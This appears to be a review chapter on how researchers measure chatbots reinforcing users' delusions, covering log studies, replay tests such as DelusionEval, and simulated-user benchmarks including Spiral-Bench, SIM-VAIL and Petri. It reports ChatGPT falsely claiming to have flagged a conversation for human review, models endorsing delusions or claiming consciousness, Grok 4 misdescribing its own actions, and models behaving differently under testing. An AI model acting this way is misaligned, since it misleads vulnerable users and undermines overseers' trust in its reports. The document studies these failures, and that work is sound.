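In Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, an overlapping team used the same logs to study whether delusional statements by one side predict such statements by the other. For each user message, their model estimates the probability P that it endorses a delusion:

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = α + β_CH·z_CH + β_HH·z_HH

The term z_CH is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages on the user, and z_HH is the accumulated influence of the user's own. Each new delusional message raises the relevant z, which then decays exponentially. The β terms set the strength of each influence. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages.

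The model fitted the logs much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, with half of it gone in less than one reply. The chatbot's influence on its own later replies had a half-life of about 2.5 replies and was, on average over the threads, the largest of the four influences. This agrees with the experiments in which Li and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies and often changed the outcome.

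Prediction over time is weaker evidence of influence than such an experiment. If a user and a chatbot spend an hour on a theory of telepathy, each side's messages will help predict the other's, even if the user would have written the same things to a more skeptical chatbot. The labels could also add false dependence between messages, because the judge read the three preceding messages when labeling each one. If a delusional message made the judge more likely to flag the next, this would show up in the model as influence.

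Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to run experiments that manipulate what a chatbot tells vulnerable users. Researchers can instead replay the logged conversations to other models, as in DelusionEval, a test built from the same logs.

### The Brooks log

Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT run to more than a million words. Fortune (2025) reports that he had no history of mental illness and spent about three weeks in a delusion before Google's Gemini helped him break free. A New York Times reporter put him in touch with Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, who analyzed the log with Brooks's permission.

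*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes what happened when Brooks realized that ChatGPT had misled him and asked it to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT said it would escalate the matter for internal review. When Brooks asked whether this was true, it said it had manually triggered a flag. A few hours later it wrote that the conversation was marked for human review as a serious incident. ChatGPT cannot start such a review, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email.

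A study of many logs would probably record this episode as only a few matches for one code. Moore and colleagues have a code for messages in which a chatbot misrepresents its abilities, but human raters confirmed only 5 of the 14 matches in their check sample. Adler could establish that the chatbot's claim was false because he read the messages in order and asked the company what its product could do. He also had the emails in which Brooks reported severe psychological harm to OpenAI's support team. The first personal reply explained how to change the name that ChatGPT called Brooks.

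Adler then ran classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab and released publicly on a sample of 200 messages from the log. They flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming that the user was unique, according to a news report, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. OpenAI therefore already had tools that would have flagged this log. Whether they would make a useful alarm also depends on how often they flag ordinary conversations. If they flagged 60% of ChatGPT's replies in those too, the high rates in Brooks's log would be much weaker evidence that something was wrong.

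One verified case is enough to prove that a chatbot can invent a safety report and stand by it when questioned, but estimating how often this happens requires much larger samples.

### Developers' own traffic

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for signs that a conversation might distort the user's beliefs, or lead the user to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". To protect privacy, the researchers worked with rates and summaries of groups of similar conversations.

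Severe potential for reality distortion, such as confirming a user's delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In 0.048%, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, for instance by acting on it. Sharma and colleagues consider this second figure a likely lower bound, since users may act on a belief without mentioning it to Claude. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

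The study comes closest to measuring drift when it describes how conversations developed. In conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, the problem usually grew worse over time, while problems with moral judgments and personal decisions usually stayed level. A Claude model judged this from summaries of groups of conversations and did not score individual replies by position. A conversation could therefore count as escalating because the user's claims became more extreme, even if Claude would have agreed just as readily with the most extreme claim at the start.

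Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied longer trends using more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion or delegation rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. New models or a change in who gives ratings may have contributed. As models make fewer simple errors, for example, fewer people may leave ratings to complain about them, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of those rated. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs up more often than average, so developers that train models on such ratings may reinforce the behavior.

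OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts users and messages instead of conversations. It estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder calculates that, with about 800 million weekly users, 0.07% would be roughly 560,000 people a week.

At such low rates, small detection errors matter a great deal, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that 100 messages in a million show real signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It would flag about 1,090 messages, about 1,000 of them wrongly, so the number of flags would be almost 11 times the true number of such messages. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates for its detector, so the size of any such bias is unknown.

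OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% measure different things, although the numbers are close. OpenAI's figure covers signs of illness in what users write, regardless of how well ChatGPT responds, while Anthropic's covers severe distortion in Claude's replies, whether or not the user is ill. OpenAI also counts users per week and Anthropic counts conversations, so a user who discusses the same conspiracy in ten separate threads in one week could count ten times in Anthropic's figure but only once in OpenAI's.

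## Replaying a fixed conversation to different models

A log shows how one model answered a user, but not how other models would have answered the same messages. To find out, researchers can replay the thread:

1. They cut an excerpt, a stretch of consecutive messages, from the thread.
2. They give the tested model everything in the excerpt up to one of the user's messages. The original chatbot's replies appear in this history as if the tested model had written them.
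3. The tested model writes the next reply, and a person or a judge scores it.
4. The researchers discard the new reply and put the original one back.
5. They add the user's next message and repeat the process until the excerpt ends.

If B is the tested model, its reply at exchange t is

b_t ~ p_B( · | s, u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, …, u_t )

The context contains only user messages and assistant replies from the original thread, and none of the tested model's own earlier replies. Suppose researchers replay the card-game thread, and the tested model answers the question about the print run by advising the man to keep his savings. They score this reply as cautious. The next context still contains the original reply, which helped him plan the print run, so the tested model has to respond to his resignation as though it had encouraged him.

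All the models read the same text, so differences between their replies can come only from the models, their settings or chance. Replay is also cheap. In the largest such study of delusional conversations, running one model through the whole test and having a judge score its replies cost between $34 and $228.

### Excerpts from 18 people's threads

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) drew on the logs collected for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* to test 16 models for 16 behaviors: five kinds of sycophancy, four behaviors linked to delusion (such as claiming to be sentient), three concerning the relationship with the user, two ways of facilitating harm and two ways of discouraging it.

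For each behavior, the researchers looked for excerpts of up to 20 messages in which it was especially common, starting with the top tenth. They favored excerpts that made sense without the rest of the conversation, and for the harm behaviors they required that the user had already expressed suicidal or violent thoughts. Eight team members then checked the candidates by hand and kept up to 50 per behavior. This left 589 different excerpts from 18 people. Some were used for more than one behavior, so there were 677 tests, with 12,591 messages in all.

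Each model wrote one reply to each user message, and the judge, GPT-5.1, scored it for the behavior that the excerpt had been chosen to show. The prevalence of a behavior is

S = (replies that show the behavior) / (all replies to the excerpts chosen for it)

Moore and colleagues averaged these rates within five categories:

| Category | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Original chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
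| Sycophancy | 9.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) | 37.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 62.2% |
| Linked to delusion | 11.2% (GPT-5.4 mini) | 70.0% (Grok 4.20) | 86.2% |
| Relationship with the user | 7.1% (GPT-5.4 mini) | 53.4% (Grok 4.20) | 67.0% |
| Facilitating harm | 0.0% (GPT-5.4 mini and nano) | 11.6% (Grok 4.20) | 11.7% |
| Discouraging harm | 5.0% (Qwen3.5-9B) | 63.2% (GPT-5.4) | 25.0% |

The original chatbots' rates are high because the researchers picked excerpts in which those chatbots had shown the behavior. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it scored well below the original rates in the replay. Comparing the tested models with each other is therefore more informative than comparing them with the originals.

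Qwen3.5-9B was the least sycophantic model but also the least likely to discourage harm, so a low rate of bad behavior does not make a model protective. The categories also combine behaviors of very different seriousness. GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in only 1.2% of its replies to the excerpts chosen for that behavior, but its rate for the whole delusion category was 15.6%, largely because it often wrote about metaphysical themes. Some matches are harmless. For example, a reply that congratulated a user on 30 days of sobriety got the top score for affirming the user.

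### Size, release date and reasoning

None of these three reliably lowered the rates. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, the middle-sized one showed the least delusion-linked behavior, at 11.2%, compared with 18.0% for the smallest and 15.6% for the largest. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest of three Claude models, scored 27.0% for relationship behaviors, twice the rate of the smallest, Haiku 4.5. Alibaba's large Qwen3.5 model scored 16 percentage points higher than its small one for delusion-linked behavior, although the two also differ in architecture.

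Newer models were sometimes much better, but a model's release date was a poor guide to how it would behave. GPT-5.4's rate of delusion-linked behavior was 34.7 points below GPT-4o's (95% interval 27.7 to 41.6), but GPT-4o was worse than the earlier GPT-4 Turbo. Google's models changed in opposite directions between versions 2.5 and 3.1. Endorsement of delusions fell from 59.8% to 32.1% in Gemini Pro and rose from 47.7% to 61.9% in the smaller Gemini Flash-Lite.

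More reasoning before the reply made little difference. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 showed 2.6 points less delusion-linked behavior, with an interval from 5.5 points less to 0.4 points more. The large Qwen model's written reasoning suggests one way extra reasoning can fail. In one case, it included a statement that the model should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but then treated the thread as role-play, and the model answered as a loving being with a mission.

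### Adding earlier messages

Moore and colleagues also tested whether a longer history changes the replies, using only GPT-5.4. They gave it the same excerpts with up to 400 of the preceding messages in the thread restored. When users had expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies to the excerpts alone and in 41.1% of its replies to the excerpts with the 350 preceding messages included.

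A longer history gives the original chatbot more chances to have shown the behavior already, which the tested model might simply copy. The researchers therefore fitted a regression with a term for each influence:

y = α + β_d · (N / 100) + β_p · (p / 0.1) + error

Here y is 1 if the reply shows the behavior and 0 otherwise, N is the number of added messages, and p is the share of earlier chatbot replies in the context that show the same behavior. With p held constant, each additional 100 messages raised the rate of relationship behaviors by about 6 percentage points and the rate of delusion-linked behaviors by about 4, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. The rates of sycophancy and facilitating harm did not clearly change.

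The rise from 30.0% to 41.1% is less certain than it looks, because the two figures come from different sets of excerpts. The first covers all the self-harm excerpts, while the second covers only those preceded by a full 350 messages, which excludes every short thread. If users who write very long threads tend to be in a worse state or harder to answer well, the rate would rise even if the added messages had no effect. The full set also has only 40 self-harm excerpts, from six people. Moore and colleagues ran another version that uses the same excerpts throughout, but they present it for delusion-linked behavior and for discouraging violence, not for self-harm.

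### One thread at three depths

Nicholls and colleagues replayed a single thread and varied how much of it the models read. One of the researchers had created the thread by chatting with GPT-5 Instant in the ChatGPT app as Lee, an invented user with depression and dissociation. It has 116 turns, apparently counting each message as one, and about 30,000 tokens. Lee comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, while the chatbot takes a name, claims to be conscious and helps him keep a log of the evidence. The researchers had planned this progression, but the one playing Lee wrote his messages in response to the chatbot's, and nobody edited the thread.

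Five models then each received test messages after no history, after the first 50 turns and after all 116. Twelve test messages appeared at all three lengths. In one, Lee wants to stop taking his psychiatric medication, and in others he asks whether the chatbot loves him or how to distance himself from his family. Four more appeared only after all 116 turns, and one of these revealed that the conversation was a test. Each model replied once to each combination of history and message, which gave 200 replies.

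Human coders rated the replies from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviors, such as accepting a delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as offering another explanation or suggesting outside help. The averages fall into two groups:

| Model | Risk | Safety | Effect of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change; risk was already 1.65 with no history |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 with no history to 2.08 with all of it |
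| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 1.50 to 2.12; safety fell from 0.71 to 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety went from 1.96 to 2.79 to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns, then stayed level |

GPT-4o denied being conscious when it had no conversation history, but claimed to be an emergent mind after the full thread. Gemini often questioned Lee's beliefs when it had only the test message, but its average score for doing so fell from 1.75 to 0.25 once it had read 50 turns. It still tried to keep him from acting on the beliefs, though it usually argued as if they were true. For example, when Lee wanted to stop his medication, Gemini urged him to stay on it so that he could keep recording glitches in the simulation.

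The same history had the opposite effect on GPT-5.2 and Claude, which treated Lee's earlier messages as evidence that he was unwell. With no history, GPT-5.2 agreed to design experiments on the simulation and offered some that might disprove it. After 50 turns, it refused the request and told Lee that his interpretations were becoming fixed. Both models also apologized for earlier replies, even though GPT-5 Instant had written them.

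Each combination had only one reply, so chance may have affected individual scores. Nicholls and colleagues checked two combinations by generating five more replies for each. Claude took the same position every time, while Grok encouraged Lee's suicidal thinking in four replies and hedged in one. This variation partly averages out over 12 test messages and is too small to explain the gap between the two groups.

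### What each design holds constant

Nicholls and colleagues kept the test message the same and changed the history before it to see how the history affected a model's answer. In the main DelusionEval test, the user, the history and the latest message all change from one excerpt to the next, so the test is better for comparing models across many real situations but unsuitable for measuring drift.

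In the main test, models also reply with less context than the full 20-message excerpt. If user and chatbot messages alternate, a model reads one message before its first reply and 19 before its tenth, with an average of ten across all its replies.

It matters which end of the history researchers extend. Nicholls and colleagues always began at the start of the thread and went further into it, so the longest history put the most extreme material right before the test message. Moore and colleagues kept the newest messages the same at every depth and lengthened the history by adding older ones.

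This may help explain why the two studies seem to disagree about OpenAI's recent models. GPT-5.2 became more protective with more history, while GPT-5.4 became less so. GPT-5.2's whole gain came between no history and 50 turns, when it first had evidence that Lee was ill. GPT-5.4 usually had several messages of the excerpt before the researchers added any history, so older messages added less new information. Models like these might respond more safely with a moderate amount of history but less safely with a very long one. The drop in Claude's safety score from 2.79 to 2.47 between 50 and 116 turns would fit that pattern, but it is a small change on one thread. A proper test would replay the same threads to the same model with many different amounts of history, from none to several hundred messages.

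### Words the model did not write

A replayed model must continue from replies it might never have given. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion in DelusionEval, so a conversation it had conducted from the start might not have reached most of the situations in the test. Moore and colleagues list this as a limitation.

Anthropic uses replay, which it calls prefilling, to test how a model continues a conversation that an older model began. In December 2025, it described giving its models real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 73% and the older Opus 4.1 in 36%. Anthropic says the test measures whether a model can recover, not how it would behave from the start.

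A model can behave very differently in replayed conversations than in ones it conducts itself. Opus 4.5 scored at least 70% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy in simulated conversations that it conducted itself. But when Anthropic replayed older conversations to Opus 4.5, the model corrected course in only 10% of them. That figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic had not selected conversations with a sycophantic reply, so some may have needed no correction. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a later replay that did select for sycophantic replies, and calls it a test under "deliberately adverse conditions".

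Direct evidence that a handover changes a model's performance comes from Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. They had one model write all the replies in a conversation except the last, then had another model write the last one. They tried every pairing of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two tests. In one test, the models answered ten questions about a passage. In the other, they followed instructions that accumulated over three exchanges, such as a length limit or a required keyword. The effect of handing over from model A to model B is

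Δ(A→B) = average of [ score(A→B) − score(B→B) ]

where B→B means that B wrote the whole conversation itself. With 72 pairings of different models in each test, chance alone should make about four differences significant at the 95% level. Khraishi and colleagues found 16 in the first test and 18 in the second.

Taking over another model's conversation helped in some cases and hurt in others. On the instructions test, GPT-5 nano succeeded 13 percentage points more often when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5 than when it continued its own work. Claude Haiku 4.5 did almost 8 points worse when it took over from GPT-5 nano. On the questions about a passage, DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse after every other model's replies than after its own, while Qwen2.5-72B did better after every other model's. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes stayed consistent with the earlier answers instead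 of checking them against the passage, which stayed in the context throughout.

Part of the effect comes from the quality of the inherited replies. Claude Sonnet's earlier answers were probably better than those GPT-5 nano would have written, and the instructions test partly rewards good work in the earlier exchanges. This design changes both the author and the quality of the replies at once, as does replaying a thread.

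If every model gained or lost the same amount from a handover, a replay could still rank them correctly. To see whether they do, Khraishi and colleagues split the effect into parts:

Δ(A→B) = μ + α_A + β_B + error

In the sum μ + α_A + β_B, μ is the average effect, α_A is the influence of the model that wrote the history, and β_B is how much the model that takes over tends to gain or lose. The sum accounts for 70% of the variation in one test and 74% in the other. On the instructions test, β was +7.8 points for GPT-5 nano and −4.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If both models inherited the same history instead of each writing its own, the gap between them would therefore shift by about 12 points.

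These tests measure accuracy, so the size of the shift may differ for sycophancy or delusion. Still, the shift is a reason to trust the large gaps in DelusionEval more than the small ones. A shift of 12 points would not erase GPT-5.4's lead of almost 35 points over GPT-4o, but it might erase GPT-5.4 mini's lead of 4.4 points over GPT-5.4.

The best argument for replay is that chatbots do sometimes take over conversations that another model began. Nicholls and colleagues point out that users continue old conversations after a company has updated its model, so a safer model may have to deal with the mistakes of a less safe one. According to Khraishi and colleagues, systems also switch models in mid-conversation when one is unavailable or when software sends a request to a different provider. In those cases, a replay tests a situation that occurs in actual use. Replay is also a fair test of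 whether a model can recover from earlier mistakes, but it cannot measure how often the model would go wrong in conversations it had handled from the start.

Nicholls and colleagues also worried that a long shared history might override the differences that training had produced between models, but they found that the models behaved more differently after the shared history than before it.

A model might also notice that the earlier replies are not its own and behave differently as a result. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models trained as assistants recognize text they have generated and react to it. In one test in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers ask eight models after a conversation whether someone else inserted any of their replies. A model that can tell when asked may still not behave differently when nobody asks. In the DelusionEval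 excerpts, the software that removed personal details sometimes put full names with professional titles into casual chats, which is another possible clue.

### How many histories are enough

Twelve test messages sent after one conversation history show how a model responds to that history, but not whether it would respond similarly to another. The statistical tests in Nicholls and colleagues' study treat the messages as the sample, so a small p-value indicates that a pattern held across the messages, not across users or delusions. A conversation about a romantic or persecutory delusion might have produced a different ranking of the models.

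Nicholls and colleagues accept that a different delusion might have somewhat different effects, but argue that how models reinforce or resist delusions depends on their training and design, not on one scenario. The gap between the two groups of models gives this argument some support. The least risky model in the worse group scored 1.51 for risk, against 0.26 for the riskier model in the better group, so another thread would have to change the scores a great deal to reverse their order. The finding that history makes some models safer is more fragile, since it depends on how clearly this thread showed that Lee was ill. The researchers have published the thread, the test messages and the replies, so others can repeat the experiment with a different history.

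The hundreds of histories in DelusionEval are excerpts from only 18 people's conversations, with between 3 and 99 from each person. Two excerpts from the same person may share a delusion, a writing style and a chatbot persona, so the second adds less information than an excerpt from someone new. To check whether any one person had determined the results, Moore and colleagues repeated their main comparisons between models 18 times, leaving out a different person each time. None of the comparisons changed direction, so it is unlikely that one unusual user produced the results, but all 18 could still differ from other users in the same way.

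### A user who cannot answer

The replay fixes the card-game designer's messages in advance, so he resigns at the next exchange even if the tested model would have persuaded him to keep his job. The model gets no credit for being persuasive, and the researchers then score how it handles a resignation it might have prevented.

The error can also favor a model. If a model would have drawn the user further into a delusion than the original chatbot did, replay doesn't test it on the messages the user would then have written. Replay can therefore make a cautious model look worse than it would be in use, and a reckless one look better.

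This matters little for the question that replay answers best, which is what a model writes at a given point in a given thread. Each score covers one reply to a message that a real person wrote. Moore and colleagues argue that simulations may struggle to produce such messages, because they grow out of long conversations about people's own circumstances. But the scores across an excerpt don't show how a whole conversation with the model would have gone. A model that gives ten good replies in a replay has corrected the original chatbot ten separate times, and the replay doesn't show whether the user would have listened to any of those corrections.

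## Conversations with simulated users

When a language model plays the card-game designer, he can react to what the chatbot tells him. If the tested model advises him to keep his savings, he may give up the print run, argue, or ask what a smaller one would cost. A live test of this kind runs in a loop:

1. Researchers write a seed prompt, which tells the simulator (the model that plays the user) who the user is, what he wants and how he behaves.
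2. The simulator writes the user's message.
3. The tested model replies. Researchers normally do not tell it that another model is playing the user.
4. The simulator reads the reply and writes the next message, and so on until the conversation reaches a set length or the simulator ends it.
5. A judge scores the tested model's replies.

If k is the seed prompt and q the simulator's probabilities, the two sides of the conversation are

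u_t ~ q( · | k, u_1, b_1, …, u_{t−1}, b_{t−1} )

b_t ~ p_B( · | s, u_1, b_1, …, u_t )

Each message depends on everything both sides have written so far, so even if two tested models receive the same first message, they could be talking to very different simulated users by exchange 10.

### Scripts with fixed user messages

Some tests that researchers call simulations use scripted user messages instead of a simulator. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) presents psychosis-bench, a set of 16 scenarios with 12 user messages each. A clinician on the team wrote all the messages in advance. The user starts out lonely or curious, forms a delusional idea in messages 4 to 6, grows more certain in messages 7 to 9 and plans to act on it in the last three. Unlike in a replay, the tested model reads its own earlier replies, but its replies cannot change the user's next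 message.

The fixed script allows a well-controlled comparison between open and veiled delusions. The scenarios come in eight pairs that share their first three messages. The user then states the delusion and the harmful plan openly in one version, and hides them behind innocent-sounding requests in the other. The eight tested models confirmed delusions and enabled harm more in the veiled versions, and offered help less often. On a scale from 0 (challenges the delusion) to 2 (amplifies it), the average over all scenarios was 0.91, ranging from 0.26 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 51 of the 128 runs, the model never suggested outside help.

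A seed prompt can make a live conversation nearly scripted. If the prompt specifies that a simulated designer resigns at exchange 7 and sells his house at exchange 10, he will probably do both whatever the chatbot says. This timetable tests every model on the same dangerous moments, but it loses much of the benefit of a user who can respond.

### A suggestible user

*Spiral-Bench* (Paech, 2025) has the open model Kimi K2 play a trusting, easily influenced "seeker". Depending on the scenario, the seeker chases a conspiracy theory, develops wild ideas with the chatbot or behaves manically. Each tested model has 30 conversations of 20 turns, the same length as in Kirgis and colleagues' audit of ChatGPT, where Kimi K2 also played the user. The judge, GPT-5, looks for protective behaviors, such as disagreeing or suggesting help, and for risky ones, such as flattery or claims of consciousness.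 It rates the intensity of each from 1 to 3, and a weighted average gives a safety score from 0 to 100.

GPT-5 had a safety score of 87 on Spiral-Bench when the test came out, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 had 22.4, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. Claude Sonnet 4 scored below GPT-4o on that test, but on psychosis-bench Claude Sonnet 4 was the safest of eight models and GPT-4o was far behind, with a delusion score of 1.08. The two tests used different simulated users, judges and scoring rules, and perhaps different versions of GPT-4o. A model that resists a user who announces a divine mission might still go along with a friendly seeker's speculation over 20 exchanges, so a safety ranking from one persona may not hold for another.

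### Thirty kinds of user

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIM-VAIL, a framework that creates 30 simulated users by pairing each of five psychiatric vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with each of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. Each user talked to each of nine models three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. A judge scored the replies from 1 to 10 for concerning behavior.

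Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores and Grok 4 the highest. The models gave concerning replies most often to users with psychosis or mania and least often to users with obsessive–compulsive disorder. The user's aim also affected the replies. Models that were otherwise safe with the obsessive–compulsive users did worse when those users sought emotional dependence or planned something risky.

Scores tended to rise as the conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. The researchers sorted the conversations by how their scores changed and found four groups: low throughout, rising gradually, rising early and staying high, and rising before recovering.

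The size of the average rise is uncertain because many conversations ended early. The simulator could stop once it judged that the audit had met its goal, for instance after the chatbot broke a rule, and half of the conversations had eight exchanges or fewer. Conversations without a failure would then be overrepresented at the late positions, which should lower the late averages. But the researchers may have filled in scores for the missing exchanges. Only 6,367 exchanges took place, yet the test for a trend has 8,060 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of scores behind it and close to the 8,100 exchanges that ten per conversation would have made. If the researchers repeated each conversation's last score, every early failure would count again at all later positions and raise the late averages.

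Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that a reply that is kind in most settings can sustain an illness in some users. In their example, a user with obsessive–compulsive disorder asks for reassurance about contamination, feels brief relief when the chatbot gives it, and so learns to ask again. The simulations can show that chatbots keep giving reassurance, but they can't show that relief strengthens the habit, because the simulated user's seed prompt already describes someone who asks repeatedly.

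### Users built from Reddit posts

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) based their simulated users on real people's writing rather than inventing personas. They found 1,166 Reddit users with at least 100 posts in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices, and matched them with users of forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. They gave GPT-5-nano five posts by each person and had it imitate that person in a 34-turn conversation. A classifier trained on Reddit posts scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the language resembled posts about delusional experiences.

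The researchers then ran the conversations of the first group again, but told the chatbot the score of the user's latest message each time. The table gives the average change in the score per turn:

| Tested model | Users from delusion-related forums | Same users, chatbot told the score | Control users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.019 | −0.013 |
| Llama-8B | +0.018 | −0.019 | −0.014 |
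| Qwen-8B | +0.020 | −0.017 | −0.012 |

The comparison between the first two columns is the strongest part of the study. Both conditions used the same personas and simulator, so the change from a rise to a fall must come from what the researchers told the chatbot. This suggests that a short warning in the context can change the course of a conversation, at least with these simulated users.

The comparison with the control users is weaker, because the researchers adapted some of the control conversations from existing collections of real chats. The sizes of the slopes are also doubtful, though their direction is more credible. With GPT-5, the first group's scores averaged 0.75 and the control group's 0.37. If the scores followed straight lines with these averages and the published slopes over 34 turns, the first group would rise from 0.40 to 1.10, on a scale that stops at 1, and the control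 group would start above it, at 0.58. Yet Shimgekar and colleagues describe the two groups as clearly separated throughout.

### Petri

Researchers can also run such tests with Petri, a general open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. In Petri, an "auditor" model probes the tested model, and a judge then scores the transcripts. The auditor can play the user and invent the results of any tools that the tested model calls. Weilnhammer and colleagues, who built SIM-VAIL on Petri, explain that the auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. An auditor that retries in this way may bring out much more from a model than an ordinary user would encounter.

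In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1) each carried out 181 seed instructions with every tested model, and three judges scored the resulting 362 transcripts per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results, while Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by acting on its own initiative and then misdescribing what it had done. Anthropic warns that the scores are meaningful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many of the seed instructions could bring out a given behavior.

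According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company gave the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to keep it independent of any one developer. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that the handover came in May 2026, together with version 3.0. An add-on to this version runs tests with the hidden instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use.

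Much of the recent work on Petri aims to make its conversations more realistic, partly because models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. In version 2.0, another model checks the auditor's messages before they are sent and returns implausible ones for rewriting. Anthropic also moved the opportunities for bad behavior to later, less conspicuous points in the conversations. Some tested models then missed them altogether, and their rates of unprompted action fell. A lower rate in a more realistic test can therefore mean that the model never detected the situation the researchers wanted to study.

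*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) examines how well Petri's coding conversations pass for real ones. The conversations' "realism win rate" rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor received real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. The tested models' rate of cheating on the coding tasks did not change significantly. An artificial conversation can evidently produce much the same result as a more realistic one, though this finding may not extend to conversations about a user's beliefs or feelings.

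### Do simulated users behave like people?

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and rarely showed realistic frustration or left things ambiguous. The paper calls this an "easy mode" because chatbots completed more tasks with simulated users than with people. The simulators also rated the chatbots more favorably than people did.

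*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reports significant differences between people and simulators in almost identical settings. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) gives simulators the same tasks that real users had in about 1,000 conversations across 16 areas of use. It compares whole collections of conversations because simulated conversations might each look plausible but together lack the variety of real users. The simulators missed some behavior typical of particular areas.

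All three studies concern practical tasks, so they don't show how closely a simulator matches a person with a delusion whose chatbot has just disagreed with him. An overly cooperative simulator might accept a cautious chatbot's first objection and follow a flattering chatbot further than most people would. Both errors would exaggerate the difference between safe and unsafe models. A seed prompt that instructs the simulator to persist could have the opposite effect, because the simulated user might ignore advice that a real person would have taken.

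Designers can quite easily make simulated messages look more human. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes simulated teenagers and adults whose messages contain typos. Shimgekar and colleagues found that their simulated users' word choice matched the posts of the person being simulated better than a random person's, with average correlations of 0.75 to 0.80 against 0.61 to 0.70. But a model given five of someone's posts can copy the style without predicting how that person would answer a chatbot.

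### Personas that fade

A simulator is also a model in a long conversation, so it can drift. Leins and colleagues simulated students with ADHD and measured their symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages. With instructions aimed at the specific behaviors that had slipped, it still fell from 26.6 to 18.9. The students talked only to a neutral partner, so nobody was trying to push them out of their role.

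If a simulated user's delusion faded in the same way, the tested model would have less and less delusional content to respond to. Its rate of harmful replies could then fall even if the model itself had not changed, and a researcher who scored only the replies might conclude that the model had recovered. This could explain some of the recoveries in SIM-VAIL. A delusion may last longer than a set of symptoms, though, because the user keeps bringing it up and each mention adds to the context. The simulated students sent 14 messages each, fewer than the seeker sends in Spiral-Bench, so a Spiral-Bench conversation is long enough for a persona to fade.

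### When the simulator changes the tested model

Two models in conversation also affect each other's habits. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, sometimes with a copy of themselves and sometimes with a different model. They converted each reply into 384 numbers that place similar texts close together. Whatever the topic, debates between copies of one model tended to end in a region typical of that model, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor.

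They then measured whether two different models, A and B, ended closer together when they debated each other:

C = 1 − ‖m_A − m_B‖ / ‖s_A − s_B‖

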